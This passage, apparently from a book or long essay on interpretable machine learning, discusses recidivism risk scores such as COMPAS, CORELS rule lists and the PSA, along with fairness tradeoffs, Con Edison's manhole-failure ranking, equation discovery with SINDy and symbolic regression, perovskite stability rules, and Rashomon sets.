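Eric Loomis objected in principle to the use of a secret score in sentencing. Wisconsin prosecutors said he had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it, but pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. COMPAS rated him high risk on all three of its scales. The judge cited these ratings, his record and the seriousness of the crime in ruling out probation, and sentenced him to an initial six years in prison. Loomis argued that he could not check the scores' accuracy without knowing how the company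 had calculated them.

The Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016) rejected this argument. The court reasoned that Loomis could check the 21 questions and answers printed in his report and could argue that other information showed the score to be wrong. The trial judge had also said that the sentence would have been the same without COMPAS. But the court limited how judges may use the score. It cannot be the deciding factor in whether an offender can live safely in the community, and any report that includes it must warn the judge that:

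- the company keeps the weights secret;
- nobody has yet validated the score on Wisconsin's population;
- some studies have raised questions about whether such scores disproportionately rate minority offenders as high risk;
- scores need constant monitoring as populations change.

The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2017, as SCOTUSblog's *Loomis v. Wisconsin* records.

The Wisconsin court treated checking the answers as an adequate substitute for checking the calculation. Rodríguez's experience suggests that it isn't, since he knew which answer was wrong and still needed other prisoners' reports to show that it mattered. Some mistakes are easy to prove even when the formula is secret. In a New York case published by FindLaw, a prisoner only had to compare two documents to show that a parole appeals unit had misreported two of his COMPAS ratings as "high" when they were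 "medium". The parole authority conceded the error, and the court required a proper review.

### How an algorithm finds the best rule list

Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, asked whether a transparent model could predict recidivism as well as COMPAS. They used records from Broward County, Florida, which the news organization ProPublica had obtained and published. The data covered 6,907 people with COMPAS scores from 2013 and 2014, and the task was to predict who would face a new charge within two years. Their algorithm, CORELS, produced this rule list:

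1. If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict a new charge.
2. Otherwise, if the person is 21 or 22 and has two or three prior offences, predict a new charge.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict a new charge.
4. Otherwise, predict no new charge.

The first rule that applies gives the prediction. A 19-year-old man with no record gets a "yes" from the first rule, and a 30-year-old woman with two prior offences reaches the last line and gets a "no".

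CORELS looks for the list that minimizes

$$R = \frac{\text{number of wrong predictions}}{N} + \lambda K$$

where $N$ is the number of training cases, $K$ is the number of rules before the final "otherwise", and $\lambda$ is the penalty for each rule. Angelino and colleagues trained on about 6,217 people at a time, so with $\lambda = 0.01$ an extra rule must correct more than 62 predictions.

Suppose a list of two rules makes 2,200 mistakes. Its error is 35.4%, and the penalty of 0.01 per rule raises its total to 37.4%. If a third rule reduced the mistakes to 2,150, the error would fall to 34.6% but the total would rise to 37.6%, so CORELS would reject the rule. If it reduced the mistakes to 2,100, the total would fall to 36.8% and CORELS would keep the rule. CORELS also rejects any rule that applies to fewer than 62 people, because it could not correct enough predictions to offset the penalty.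 This helps keep coincidences out of the model. CORELS produced the list above with a lower penalty of 0.005, which requires each rule to correct about 31 predictions or more.

Finding the best list is difficult because the order of the rules matters. Angelino and colleagues started with about 122 possible conditions, which can form more than 210 million lists of four rules. CORELS uses branch and bound, the same general strategy as RiskSLIM, the algorithm behind the 2HELPS2B seizure score. It builds lists one rule at a time and, for each list, calculates the lowest total that any longer version could reach.

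For example, suppose the best complete list found so far has a total of 36.8%. CORELS then reaches a list that starts with two different rules, which alone mispredict 35% of all training cases. Later rules cannot correct those mistakes, because the first rule that applies to a case always decides its prediction. Even if the rest of the list were perfect, the total would be at least 35% plus 2% for the two rules, or 37%. CORELS can therefore discard every list that begins with those two rules without evaluating any of them.

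CORELS can also save time by comparing lists that contain the same rules in a different order. These lists cover the same people, so it keeps only the most accurate one. It usually finds the best list within seconds and takes up to about ten minutes to prove that no better one exists. As with RiskSLIM, the proof covers only the training cases and the conditions the researchers supplied. If they had divided ages differently, another list might have been better.

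*Generalized and Scalable Optimal Sparse Decision Trees* (2020) introduced GOSDT, which does the same for decision trees. It penalizes each leaf, or endpoint of the tree. Older programs choose the best first question, then the best next one, and never revisit those choices, so their trees can be needlessly large. In an example from Rudin and colleagues, an older program called CART built a tree with 16 leaves, and GOSDT found one with nine. If a user stops GOSDT early, it reports how far its current tree could be from the best possible one.

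The main limitation is the number of inputs. According to Rudin and colleagues, the best methods in 2021 could handle thousands of cases and tens of yes-or-no inputs in about ten minutes. *Fast Sparse Decision Tree Optimization via Reference Ensembles* (2021) made GOSDT faster by using a black-box model to guide the search. On the Florida data and a set of credit records, this version was about as accurate on held-out cases as a commercial program for optimal trees and reached that accuracy sooner.

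### How the simple models compare with COMPAS

The rule lists from CORELS correctly predicted whether a person would face a new charge in 66.5% of held-out cases. COMPAS was right in 66.0%, counting a medium or high score as a prediction of a new charge. The accuracy of each varied by nearly two percentage points between test samples, so a half-point difference means little. Neither model is very accurate, since about 46% of the people faced a new charge and always predicting "no" would have been right 54% of the time.

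Julia Dressel and Hany Farid made a similar comparison in 2018 and added human predictions. They recruited 400 people online, showed each 50 short descriptions of Broward County defendants, and asked who would commit another crime within two years. The participants were right 62% of the time on average. Chicago Policy Review's *Can an Algorithm Identify Repeat Offenders?* reports that a logistic regression using the seven facts in those descriptions was right 66.6% of the time, compared with 65.4% for COMPAS. A regression using only age and the number of previous convictions did almost exactly as well as COMPAS.

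Holsinger and colleagues, several of whom worked for the US courts, objected that the experiment had made the task too easy for people. The descriptions contained almost nothing but facts known to predict crime, while a judge also has to deal with irrelevant and misleading information. The participants also learned after each answer whether they had been right, which judges rarely find out. Even with these advantages, the participants were less accurate than COMPAS by a statistically significant margin.

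Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, tested these objections with 645 participants and four sets of records. They first repeated the original experiment with small changes and got similar results:

| Study of Broward County data | People | COMPAS | Simple model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angelino and colleagues | not tested | 66.0% | 66.5% (rule list) |
| Dressel and Farid | 62% | 65.4% | 66.6% (regression) |
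| Lin and colleagues | 64% | 65% | 68% (regression) |

People did worse under more realistic conditions. COMPAS and the regression were both right 89% of the time when predicting rearrest for a violent crime, compared with 83% for people who received feedback and 60% for people who didn't. Predicting that nobody would be rearrested would also have been right 89% of the time, because only 11% of the Florida defendants were rearrested for a violent crime. The participants overestimated the risk even though the researchers had told them how rare these rearrests were.

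A better test is whether people and models can identify those at highest risk. Lin and colleagues gave participants 15 facts about each person in a group from one southwestern state, and no feedback. The half of the group that participants judged riskiest included 58% of those who later returned to prison, compared with 50% for a random half. The riskiest half included 74% when ranked by an existing tool, the LSI-R (Level of Service Inventory–Revised), and 80% when ranked by a regression using the same 15 facts.

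Lin and colleagues' results support using a formula instead of unaided judgement, but give no reason to keep the formula secret. Their own regression, an ordinary weighted sum, did at least as well as the existing tools on these tests.

### The same methods in two states

*In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2020) made a broader comparison. It predicted six kinds of crime over six months and over two years, using records of 1,954 people from Broward County and about 250,000 records from Kentucky. The table shows the gap in AUC between the best interpretable model and the best black box across the six kinds of crime.

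| Difference in AUC | Within two years | Within six months |
|---|---|---|
| Broward County | 0.003 to 0.017 | 0.002 to 0.026 |
| Kentucky | 0.007 to 0.009 | 0.004 to 0.015 |

These differences are small, probably because recidivism is so hard to predict that many models reach about the same limit. But the comparison favours interpretable models in two ways. Wang and colleagues counted a regression as a black box if it had too many terms to read, and on the Florida data the best black box was sometimes one of these regressions rather than a more complex method. The interpretable models that did best in Florida were additive models, including EBMs, not the simplest ones.

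RiskSLIM produced much shorter models. Its scores for any new offence within two years have three items each, worth 1 point apiece:

| Broward County | Kentucky |
|---|---|
| Aged 31 or under | At least 2 prior arrests |
| At least 4 prior misdemeanour charges | At least 3 prior arrests |
| A charge within the last three years | At least 5 prior arrests |

In both places, total scores of 0, 1, 2 and 3 correspond to risks of 12%, 27%, 50% and 73%. The Kentucky score depends only on the number of prior arrests. Someone with two has a 27% risk, and someone with five or more has a 73% risk. This simplicity made RiskSLIM less accurate at ranking people in Kentucky than the other interpretable models.

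The two scores differ because the populations do, and models trained in one place did worse in the other. When Wang and colleagues predicted new offences within two years, black boxes trained in Kentucky lost between 0.035 and 0.060 of AUC in Florida. Black boxes trained in Florida lost 0.051 to 0.086 in Kentucky, and interpretable models also lost 0.046 to 0.120. These losses are much larger than the differences between interpretable models and black boxes, so where the training data come from may matter more than which kind of model a court uses.

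Part of the loss may come from differing definitions of recidivism. The researchers counted any new charge in Florida, but only charges that led to a conviction in Kentucky. Risk also peaked at different ages, from about 18 to 29 in Florida and in the early to mid 30s in Kentucky. Wang and colleagues recommend training models on local data and updating them regularly. That is easier for a large state than for a small county, which may have too few cases to train a reliable model.

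### A randomized trial of a published score

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is a published alternative to COMPAS, used before trial in several states. Arnold Ventures, the philanthropic organization that created it, also helped fund the work by Wang and colleagues. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) describes how the PSA works. It uses the person's age and eight other factors, drawn mainly from previous convictions and missed court dates, but not race or sex. These factors produce a six-point score for the risk of missing court, another for the risk of a new crime, and a yes-or-no warning about violent crime. A separate set of published rules combines these results with other considerations to produce a recommendation, which the judge can ignore.

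The same researchers tested the PSA in Dane County, Wisconsin, in a trial that assigned cases over 30 months from 2017 to 2019. A court employee numbered the cases as they arrived, and the number determined whether the judge would see the PSA, which made the assignment close to random. In both groups, judges had other information about the defendant, including the facts that go into the PSA. They decided whether to release the defendant on a signature bond, which requires no deposit, or to set cash bail.

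*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) summarizes the finding that seeing the PSA had, on average, a negligible effect on judges' decisions and on what defendants did afterwards. Judges who saw it were more lenient towards women, but their decisions about men hardly changed. An average near zero could also hide opposite effects, such as judges becoming stricter with some men and more lenient with others.

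The trial compared a readable score with no score, so it cannot show whether judges would have used a black box differently. It also leaves other questions open, which later researchers have tried to answer with the same data:

- *Longitudinal Causal Inference with Selective Eligibility* (2024) deals with repeat arrests. A person enters the trial a second time only if police arrest them again, which may depend on what the judge decided the first time. Earlier analyses avoided this problem by using only first arrests.
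- *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) compares judges' choices between signature bonds and cash bail with the PSA's recommendations.
- *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) reassigns cases to simulated judges with different biases, to see how much these biases could shift the measured effect. The simulations measure changes from the trial's original estimate, so they do not provide a new estimate of the PSA's effect.
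- *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation* (2021) uses the data to look for better scoring rules that would be just as transparent.

*Triage Score* (2026) proposes a new kind of risk score, using data from a later trial with a similar design in four Utah counties. Judges there made their first decision about release from files alone, without a hearing. The files contained the charges, a police statement of the reasons for the arrest, any criminal history the judge chose to look up and, in half of the design, the PSA. A score might matter more here than in Dane County, because the judge has less other information.

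### Bias in arrest records

The most serious objection to readable scores is that they can be as unfair as secret ones. ProPublica's 2016 investigation, *Machine Bias*, accused COMPAS of racial bias. *Algorithmic fairness*, a 2025 article on regulation, recounts that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as comparable white defendants to have been rated higher risk. White defendants who did reoffend were almost twice as likely as Black ones to have been rated low risk.

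Angelino and colleagues found a similar pattern in their rule lists, which do not use race. Even when they offered race as an input, none of the best lists included it. But Black defendants in the Florida data tended to be younger and had an average of 4.4 past crimes on record, compared with 2.6 for white defendants. The rules about age and prior offences therefore applied to them more often.

Whether such a pattern is unfair depends partly on the definition of fairness. Defenders of COMPAS point out that a given score means about the same chance of rearrest for Black and white defendants. That is calibration within each group. ProPublica compared the rates of mistakes instead. The two standards conflict whenever the groups reoffend at different rates and prediction is imperfect. Suppose that 60% of people rated high risk reoffend, and 20% of those rated low risk, in both of these groups:

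| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| People who reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Rated high risk | 750 | 250 |
| Rated low risk | 250 | 750 |
| Rated high risk among those who do not reoffend | 300 of 500 (60%) | 100 of 700 (14%) |
| Rated low risk among those who reoffend | 50 of 500 (10%) | 150 of 300 (50%) |

The ratings mean the same thing in both groups, but a person in group A who will not reoffend is four times as likely to get a high rating. Equalizing these error rates would make a rating mean different things in different groups. Even a readable formula cannot avoid this choice. Wang and colleagues chose calibration and a measure of how well a model ranks people within each group. On Kentucky data, their RiskSLIM score and EBM approximately met both standards for Black and white defendants and for men and women. The PSA's score for new crimes was poorly calibrated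 at its higher values.

These data record arrests and charges rather than crimes. Suppose 30% of people in each of two districts reoffend, but police arrest two-thirds of the reoffenders in the first district and one-third in the second. The records will show recidivism rates of 20% and 10%. A model trained on these records will rate people in the first district as twice as risky, and it will appear well calibrated on held-out records because they contain the same bias. Prior arrests, one of the most useful inputs, will be skewed in the same way. The accuracy figures for COMPAS, the rule lists and the regressions all have this weakness.

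Measuring reoffending by convictions, as Wang and colleagues did in Kentucky, excludes new arrests that did not lead to a conviction. But some of the bias remains, because nobody is convicted of a crime that police never investigated. In *Fairness Deconstructed*, Movva (2021) argues that much research on fair algorithms neglects such problems with the data and concentrates on equalizing measurements of the model's output across groups.

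### What a defendant can contest

The usual reply is that a readable score lets defendants and their lawyers see these problems and argue about them. Angelino and colleagues claim only that the fairness of a transparent model is much easier to debate, not that their rule lists are fair. Their list predicts a new charge for a 22-year-old man with two prior offences. If one of those offences is someone else's, he can show that the list should predict no new charge. A lawyer could also object to the first rule, which predicts a new charge for every man aged 18 to 20, even those with no record, but not for women of the same age. Loomis objected to the use of sex in COMPAS but could not find out how much difference it made.

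The secrecy of the COMPAS formula has also confused the debate about race. ProPublica fitted its own formula to the COMPAS scores and found that race still made a difference after accounting for age and criminal history. Wang and colleagues object that this formula is a post-hoc explanation, and that its race term does not show that COMPAS itself uses race. For example, if COMPAS treats age as a curve and ProPublica's formula treats it as a straight line, the race term may absorb part of the mismatch. If the COMPAS formula were published, anyone could check whether it uses race. The objection does not affect ProPublica's finding about mistakes, which researchers can count without knowing the formula.

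Points also make it easier for a judge to adjust for something the score omits. Wang and colleagues suggest that a judge might subtract 3 points for drug treatment from someone who had 4 points for drug arrests. Such an adjustment is a guess, and nobody has checked whether the adjusted total would still match the real risk.

Judges may also use the same score differently. Wang and colleagues cite a study of Kentucky in which the gap between white and Black defendants' release rates seemed to grow after the state adopted the PSA. Within each county, both groups benefited about equally, but judges in different counties applied the score differently, and white defendants benefited more overall. Publishing the formula did not prevent the gap from growing. Green, in *The False Promise of Risk Assessments*, argues more generally that risk scores give people many new opportunities to use discretion,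 and so fail to make decisions objective. Green considers them a poor way to challenge the central role of imprisonment in American justice.

Contesting a score works best when the record contains a factual mistake. It helps less when the arrests on a person's record are real but police would have made fewer in another neighbourhood. A lawyer can then argue that arrests should count for less, but the records do not show how much less. Wang and colleagues argue that abolishing scores would not solve this, because judges without a score also rely on criminal history. In the Dane County trial, judges had that history with or without a score, and their decisions were on average almost the same.

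## Equations and repair rankings in engineering

Like a parole board, a power company planning maintenance must rank thousands of cases by risk, using records kept for other purposes. Engineers also use interpretable models to find equations that describe how a physical system behaves.

### Ranking New York's manholes

Con Edison, New York City's power company, has about 94,000 miles of underground cable. In Manhattan, at least 5% of the low-voltage cables date from before 1930. When the insulation on these cables breaks down, it can catch fire, and the manhole may smoke, burn or explode. In 2004 the company began working with Columbia University to find out whether it could predict failures from its records. Rudin was one of the researchers who worked on the manholes.

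*Analytics for Power Grid Distribution Reliability in New York City* (Rudin, Ertekin and colleagues, 2014) describes data that included some records from as far back as the 1880s. The most useful records were more than 150,000 "trouble tickets", the notes that dispatchers typed while directing repairs. Each dispatcher used their own shorthand, and together they wrote "service box", a type of manhole, in at least 38 ways.

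The records were also hard to combine. *Machine Learning for the New York City Power Grid* (Rudin, Waltz and colleagues, 2012) explains how the team worked out which cables entered which manholes. Matching manhole identifiers worked for only about half of the cable records. Correcting the identifiers, and assuming that a cable runs to the nearest plausible manhole, raised the share to about three-quarters. About 5% of the matched cables were impossibly long, which helped the team find further mistakes.

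The ranking model gives each manhole a score $s$, a weighted sum of facts such as the number of past events and the number of cables of a given age. The algorithm that sets the weights, the P-Norm Push, minimizes

$$\sum_{k}\Big(\sum_{i} e^{-(s_i - s_k)}\Big)^p$$

where $i$ runs over the manholes that had a serious event and $k$ over those that didn't. The inner sum is large when a trouble-free manhole scores higher than many troubled ones. Suppose it is 1 for one trouble-free manhole and 3 for another. If $p$ is 1, the second counts three times as much as the first, but if $p$ is 4, it counts 81 times as much. A high $p$ therefore makes the algorithm concentrate on mistakes at the top of the list, where the company will send its crews first.

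The researchers developed hundreds of inputs for this model, so it is decomposable rather than simulatable. *Report cards for manholes* (Radeva, Rudin and colleagues, 2009) presents a tool that helps engineers check the model by collecting the evidence on a single manhole. One card, for a manhole in Chinatown, lists 14 tickets, five inspections and cables installed between 1931 and 2004. The manhole was the source of the trouble in 10 of the 14 events. Before the tool existed, compiling an incomplete version of such a report took days.

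A separate, less readable model sorts the tickets into serious events, possible warnings and irrelevant calls. It uses 5,000 to 15,000 variables, including whether particular words appear. The ranking model learns from its labels, so sorting mistakes can affect the ranking.

### The black box and the data errors

In the 2026 AIhub interview, Rudin recalled that the black box she first tried on the power grid "was a disaster", recommending repairs that made no sense. She then switched to very simple models, which Con Edison's engineers could read. The engineers helped find faults in both the models and the data. After that, the simple models became much more accurate than the black boxes had been.

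The published papers give less credit to the type of model. Rudin, Waltz and colleagues write that data cleaning was the key to success, and that any reasonable algorithm would do well with well-constructed inputs but none would with bad ones. Neither paper gives accuracy figures for a black box on the same manholes, but according to AIhub's *#AAAI2022 invited talk* (2022), a report on a lecture by Rudin, the team tried everything from the most basic models to the most powerful and found "no performance difference".

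Both accounts can be true if the early black box was trained on uncorrected data and the later comparison used corrected data. The simple models would then have improved accuracy mainly by helping people find errors in the data, and a black box trained on the corrected data might have done just as well.

The 2012 paper describes several errors that could have produced senseless advice:

- If a faulty match links a cable to a few failures that happened elsewhere, the cable looks dangerous and rises to the top of the list.
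- Some databases recorded times in different time zones. The consequences of a failure could then appear to come before it, and some models made perfect predictions by detecting them.
- Crews often install extra neutral (ground) cables after a serious event. The cable records showed only the recent state of the grid, so these cables seemed to have been there before the event.

Any model can learn these false patterns, but an engineer who sees that neutral cables raise a manhole's predicted risk can ask why. In this case, the researchers stopped using the neutral-cable data.

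Steve Ierome, an experienced Con Edison engineer, suggested that minor incidents such as flickering lights warned of serious ones nearby. The researchers could not read the tickets at first and did not trust them, but Ierome was right. The engineers' intuition was less helpful about timing. They had expected predictions over about 60 days to be useful, but the early data could not support them, so the team predicted events over a year instead.

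### The blind test and the effect of repairs

Con Edison tested the ranking on events it had withheld from the researchers. Of the 27,212 manholes in the Bronx, 18 had a serious event in 2009. The top 10% of the list contained eight of these (44%), compared with about two expected in a random 10%. The next 10% contained two more. With only 18 events, however, the true share for the top 10% could plausibly be anywhere from 22% to 69%. Even in that group, only one manhole in 340 had a serious event, so the ranking is useful for deciding where to inspect first but cannot identify which manhole will have one.

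The team had more failures to learn from on the feeders, the larger cables that carry power from substations. For these it used live data and built a new model every four hours. The 15% of feeders ranked most vulnerable accounted for less than 30% of failures in 2005 and more than 60% by 2008.

AIhub reported that acting on the top tenth of the Bronx list could have reduced serious events by up to 44%. That figure assumes that inspections would have prevented every serious event at those manholes. In Manhattan, Rudin, Ertekin and colleagues found that urgent repairs reduced the rate of serious and minor events by 25% among the 5,000 manholes that the model ranked as most vulnerable. If repairs had reduced serious events by the same percentage in the top tenth of the Bronx list, they would have prevented about two of the borough's 18 serious events.

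The 25% figure comes from comparing repaired manholes with similar unrepaired ones. The researchers could not run a randomized trial because Con Edison had to keep maintaining the grid. Maintenance also distorts the data, much as intensive care did for pneumonia patients with asthma. Con Edison replaces transformers at any sign of trouble, so nobody can tell how many would have failed, and a model may learn that the warning signs are harmless.

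### Finding equations with SINDy

A ranking can show which component is most likely to fail, but an engineer who wants to predict how a machine will move needs an equation for how it changes over time. *Discovering governing equations from data* (Brunton, Proctor and Kutz, 2015) introduced SINDy (sparse identification of nonlinear dynamics), a method for finding such an equation. SINDy assumes that a system's rate of change is a sum of a few simple terms.

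Suppose a weight is attached to a spring. Let $x$ be its distance in metres from its resting position and $v$ its velocity. The true acceleration is $-4x - 0.5v$, where the first term comes from the spring and the second from friction. An engineer who doesn't know this takes four measurements, each with an error of up to 0.1:

| $x$ | $v$ | Measured acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −4.4 |
| 1 | −1 | −3.6 |
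| −1 | 1 | 3.5 |
| −1 | −1 | 4.6 |

SINDy then proceeds as follows:

1. The engineer chooses a library of possible terms, here a constant, $x$, $v$ and $xv$.
2. An ordinary regression fits all of them, giving $0.025 - 4.025x - 0.475v + 0.075xv$.
3. The program deletes every term whose coefficient is smaller than a cutoff, say 0.1. This removes the constant and $xv$.
4. It fits the remaining terms again and repeats the deletion until nothing changes. The result is $-4.025x - 0.475v$.

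The four-term formula fits the measurements perfectly because it also fits their errors. If the engineer stretches the spring further, so that $x$ and $v$ are both 4, that formula predicts an acceleration of −16.8, while the two-term formula correctly predicts −18.0.

Brunton and colleagues tested SINDy on simulated systems whose equations they already knew. One was the Lorenz system, a simplified model of air currents with three equations and seven terms in all. SINDy chose from a library of 56 terms for each equation, or 168 altogether, and found the right seven, with coefficients within 0.03% of the true values. It learned from 100,000 time points, so the data were small only in having three variables.

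SINDy can fail when measurements are noisy. The engineer often has to calculate rates of change from successive measurements, which magnifies the noise. On the Lorenz system, heavy noise made SINDy choose the wrong terms before it made the coefficients very inaccurate, so a user might get a short, plausible equation with the wrong structure. On another system, noise left the terms correct but put some coefficients almost 8% off.

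Adding terms to the library can also make SINDy less reliable. In a system whose variables decayed at different rates, it worked with squares and cubes but not reliably once fourth and fifth powers were added, because combinations of these could be mistaken for the true terms.

A missing term is harder to notice. The force on a pendulum depends on the sine of its angle $\theta$. If the library contains only powers of $\theta$, the best available formula may be close to $\theta - \theta^3/6$. At 0.5 radians (29°), this formula agrees with the sine to three decimal places. At 3 radians, when the pendulum is almost upside down, the sine is 0.14 but the formula gives −1.5, so the predicted force points the wrong way.

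Extrapolation caused a similar failure in a simulation of fluid flowing past a cylinder. Brunton and colleagues reduced 292,500 numbers describing the flow to three variables. SINDy found equations of the right form when the data included the flow's approach to its regular swirling pattern. With data from only the regular pattern, it selected incorrect cubic terms and could not describe how the pattern developed. Even the better model only roughly matched a flow that started with swirls twice as large. Allowing more terms made the match almost perfect but made the equations longer and harder to read.

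### Symbolic regression

SINDy can use only the terms in its library, while symbolic regression builds its own, usually by a process modelled on evolution. The program starts with random formulas made from variables, constants and operations such as addition and square roots. It keeps the more accurate ones, changes them by replacing a symbol or swapping parts between two formulas, and repeats this over many generations. Brunton and colleagues warn that the search is slow, does not scale well to large systems and can overfit unless the program limits the formulas' complexity.

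PySR, a free program by the physicist Miles Cranmer, evolves several populations of formulas at once, simplifying them and adjusting their constants. It returns a list of the most accurate formula it has found at each level of complexity, leaving out any that are no more accurate than a simpler one.

Suppose an engineer times the swing of four pendulums. Their lengths $L$ are 0.25, 1, 2.25 and 4 metres, and a full swing takes 1.02, 1.99, 3.02 and 4.00 seconds. The table compares five candidate formulas, counting each variable, constant and operation as one symbol:

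| Formula for the time | Symbols | Typical error (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| $2.51$ | 1 | 1.11 |
| $L + 0.63$ | 3 | 0.38 |
| $2.004\sqrt{L}$ | 4 | 0.014 |
| $1.06 + 0.77L$ | 5 | 0.19 |
| $0.015 + 1.994\sqrt{L}$ | 6 | 0.013 |

The fourth formula is longer and less accurate than the third, so the program can discard it. Choosing between the third and the fifth takes judgement. PySR's usual rule is to choose the formula where the error falls most steeply for each added symbol, which here is the third. The third is also the correct law, since physics gives the constant as 2.006. The extra 0.015 in the fifth only fits measurement error and implies that a pendulum of zero length would take 0.015 seconds to swing.

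### Predicting which crystals form

Materials scientists have used a similar search to improve a rule that is more than 90 years old. Perovskites are crystals with the general formula ABX₃, in which six X ions surround each B ion and the larger A ions fill the spaces between these groups. They are useful in solar cells and catalysts, but many combinations of elements with the right formula form some other structure. Victor Goldschmidt's tolerance factor predicts which ones will work from the radii of the three ions:

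$$t = \frac{r_A + r_X}{\sqrt{2}\,(r_B + r_X)}$$

A value near 1 means that the ions fit together well. Bartel, Sutton and colleagues (2018), in *New Tolerance Factor to Predict the Stability of Perovskite Oxides and Halides*, tested this rule on 576 compounds that chemists had already tried to make. Even with the best possible cutoffs, from 0.825 to 1.059, it was right for only 74% of them. The researchers used a program called SISSO, which searches a huge number of formulas for the one that best separates the two groups. It found

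$$\tau = \frac{r_X}{r_B} + \frac{n_A\,\rho}{\ln \rho} - n_A^2$$

where $n_A$ is the charge on the A ion and $\rho$ is the A ion's radius divided by the B ion's. A value below 4.18 predicts a perovskite.

For example, LaAlO₃ and NaBeCl₃ both have a $t$ of 1.0, so the old rule predicts that both are perovskites, but only LaAlO₃ is. With standard ionic radii, $\tau$ is about 1.8 for LaAlO₃ and 5.8 for NaBeCl₃, which puts them on the correct sides of the cutoff. Much of the difference comes from the first term of the formula, which is large when the B ion is small compared with the X ions. Beryllium is too small to hold six chloride ions around it.

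The new rule is more accurate for every type of compound:

| Compounds | Accuracy of $t$ | Accuracy of $\tau$ |
|---|---|---|
| Oxides | 83% | 92% |
| Fluorides | 83% | 92% |
| Chlorides | 51% | 90% |
| Bromides | 56% | 93% |
| Iodides | 33% | 91% |
| All 576 | 74% | 92% |

SISSO found the formula using 460 of the compounds. On the other 116, $\tau$ was right 94% of the time, so the improvement is not just overfitting. Both rules correctly classify 94% of perovskites, but $\tau$ is more accurate overall because it misclassifies only 11% of nonperovskites, compared with 51% for $t$.

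The evidence that $\tau$ works for double perovskites, which contain two kinds of B ion, is weaker. Bartel and colleagues report that $\tau$ was right for 91% of 918 known compounds. But 868 of these were perovskites, so always answering "perovskite" would have been right 95% of the time. The reported figures imply that $\tau$ correctly rejected only about 30 of the other 50. This is a reason to be cautious about the 23,314 new double perovskites the researchers predict to be stable.

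$\tau$ is easy to calculate, but it is harder to explain why it works. Its logarithmic term is smallest when the A ion is about 2.7 times as large as the B ion, so the formula favours that ratio. Goldschmidt derived his rule from crystal geometry, whereas SISSO selected this expression because it fitted the data.

Both rules also depend on which radii people use. *Band-like Carriers in a Soft, Anharmonic Lattice* (2026), a review of lead-based perovskites, notes that some of these materials have a whole molecule in the A position. A molecule has no obvious radius, so choosing one is "a modelling decision rather than a measurement". The review therefore uses Goldschmidt's factor to describe trends, not as a law.

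### How physics constrains a formula

Engineers can reject some formulas by checking their units, without collecting more data. In the pendulum example, $L + 0.63$ gives an answer in metres, but a time must be in seconds. Bartel's $\tau$ passes this test because it uses only charges and ratios of radii, so it gives the same answer in any unit of length. SINDy's cutoff, however, depends on the units. If the engineer measured the spring in kilometres instead of metres, the coefficient of the false term $xv$ would rise from 0.075 to 75, and SINDy would keep the term. Users therefore need to put their variables on comparable scales first.

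Conservation laws rule out other formulas. Friction takes energy out of the moving weight at a rate proportional to $0.5v^2$. If a noisy fit had given the friction term a plus sign, the equation would predict that the weight swings further and further with nothing pushing it, and an engineer would know the equation was wrong however well it matched the measurements. A similar check applies to the fluid example. The basic equations of that flow contain products of two quantities but not three, so cubic terms are suspect, although physicists have shown that they can arise legitimately as an approximation once the flow has settled.

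No comparable law specifies how many points a previous arrest should add to a risk score. Doctors know some constraints, for example that asthma should not protect people from pneumonia, but these rarely determine the shape of a curve.

Repeatable tests may matter even more. An engineer who doubts the pendulum formula can build a longer pendulum, and a chemist can try to make a compound that $\tau$ predicts to be stable. A court cannot both release and detain the same defendant to compare the results. Con Edison's position is closer to the court's, because it cannot leave a dangerous manhole unrepaired to find out whether the model was right.

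## What theory says about simple models on noisy data

Many datasets allow many different models with about the same error rate. The statistician Leo Breiman (2001) named this the Rashomon effect, after the 1950 film in which four characters give different accounts of the same crime. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, treats the tie between simple and complex models on New York's manhole records as an example.

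Breiman thought that accuracy usually required complexity. He gave decision trees an A+ for interpretability but a B for prediction. Rudin replies that he was grading CART, a tree-building program he had helped create in 1984, and not the best trees that exist. She and her colleagues have since argued that the Rashomon effect makes simple, accurate models likely to exist.

### The set of good models

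A Rashomon set contains every model in a class whose error is close to the lowest in that class:

$$\hat{R}(\mathcal{F}, \theta) = \{ f \in \mathcal{F} : \hat{L}(f) \le \hat{L}(\hat{f}) + \theta \}$$

Here $\mathcal{F}$ is the class of models, such as all decision trees with up to five levels of questions. $\hat{L}(f)$ is a model's error on the training cases, $\hat{f}$ is the model with the lowest error, and $\theta$ is a margin that the researcher chooses, often 1 to 3 percentage points. If the best tree is wrong in 28% of cases and the margin is 2 points, the Rashomon set contains every tree that is wrong in at most 30%. The "true" Rashomon set uses each model's error on the whole population instead of the training cases. Researchers can't compute it because they don't have data on the whole population.

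The Rashomon ratio is the fraction of the model class that belongs to the Rashomon set. It can be tiny even when the set is huge. *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (Heile, McTavish and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of about 8.4 × 10¹⁸ possible decision trees with four levels of questions about 20 yes-or-no inputs. If only one in a trillion of those trees were good, 8.4 million would still be good.

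### From many good models to a simple one

*A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes* (Semenova, Rudin and Parr, 2019) examines when a large set must include a simple model. It considers a complex class of models that contains a simpler one, such as the class of all weighted sums, which contains the scoring systems, whose few weights are whole numbers.

Their first argument treats the simple models as a random sample of the complex class. Suppose 1% of the complex models are good and there are 500 simple ones. The chance that none of the 500 is good is $0.99^{500}$, or less than 1%. But the ratios that Semenova and colleagues measured on real data were far smaller. They described a ratio of $10^{-37}$% as large, and at that level a random sample would need more than $10^{39}$ simple models to be likely to include a good one. They acknowledge that random sampling is artificial. Real simple models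 may be spread more evenly through the complex class, and their second argument relies on this. It makes three assumptions:

1. Every good complex model has a simple model close to it.
2. Models that are close together have similar errors.
3. The Rashomon set is large enough to contain some complex models together with everything close to them.

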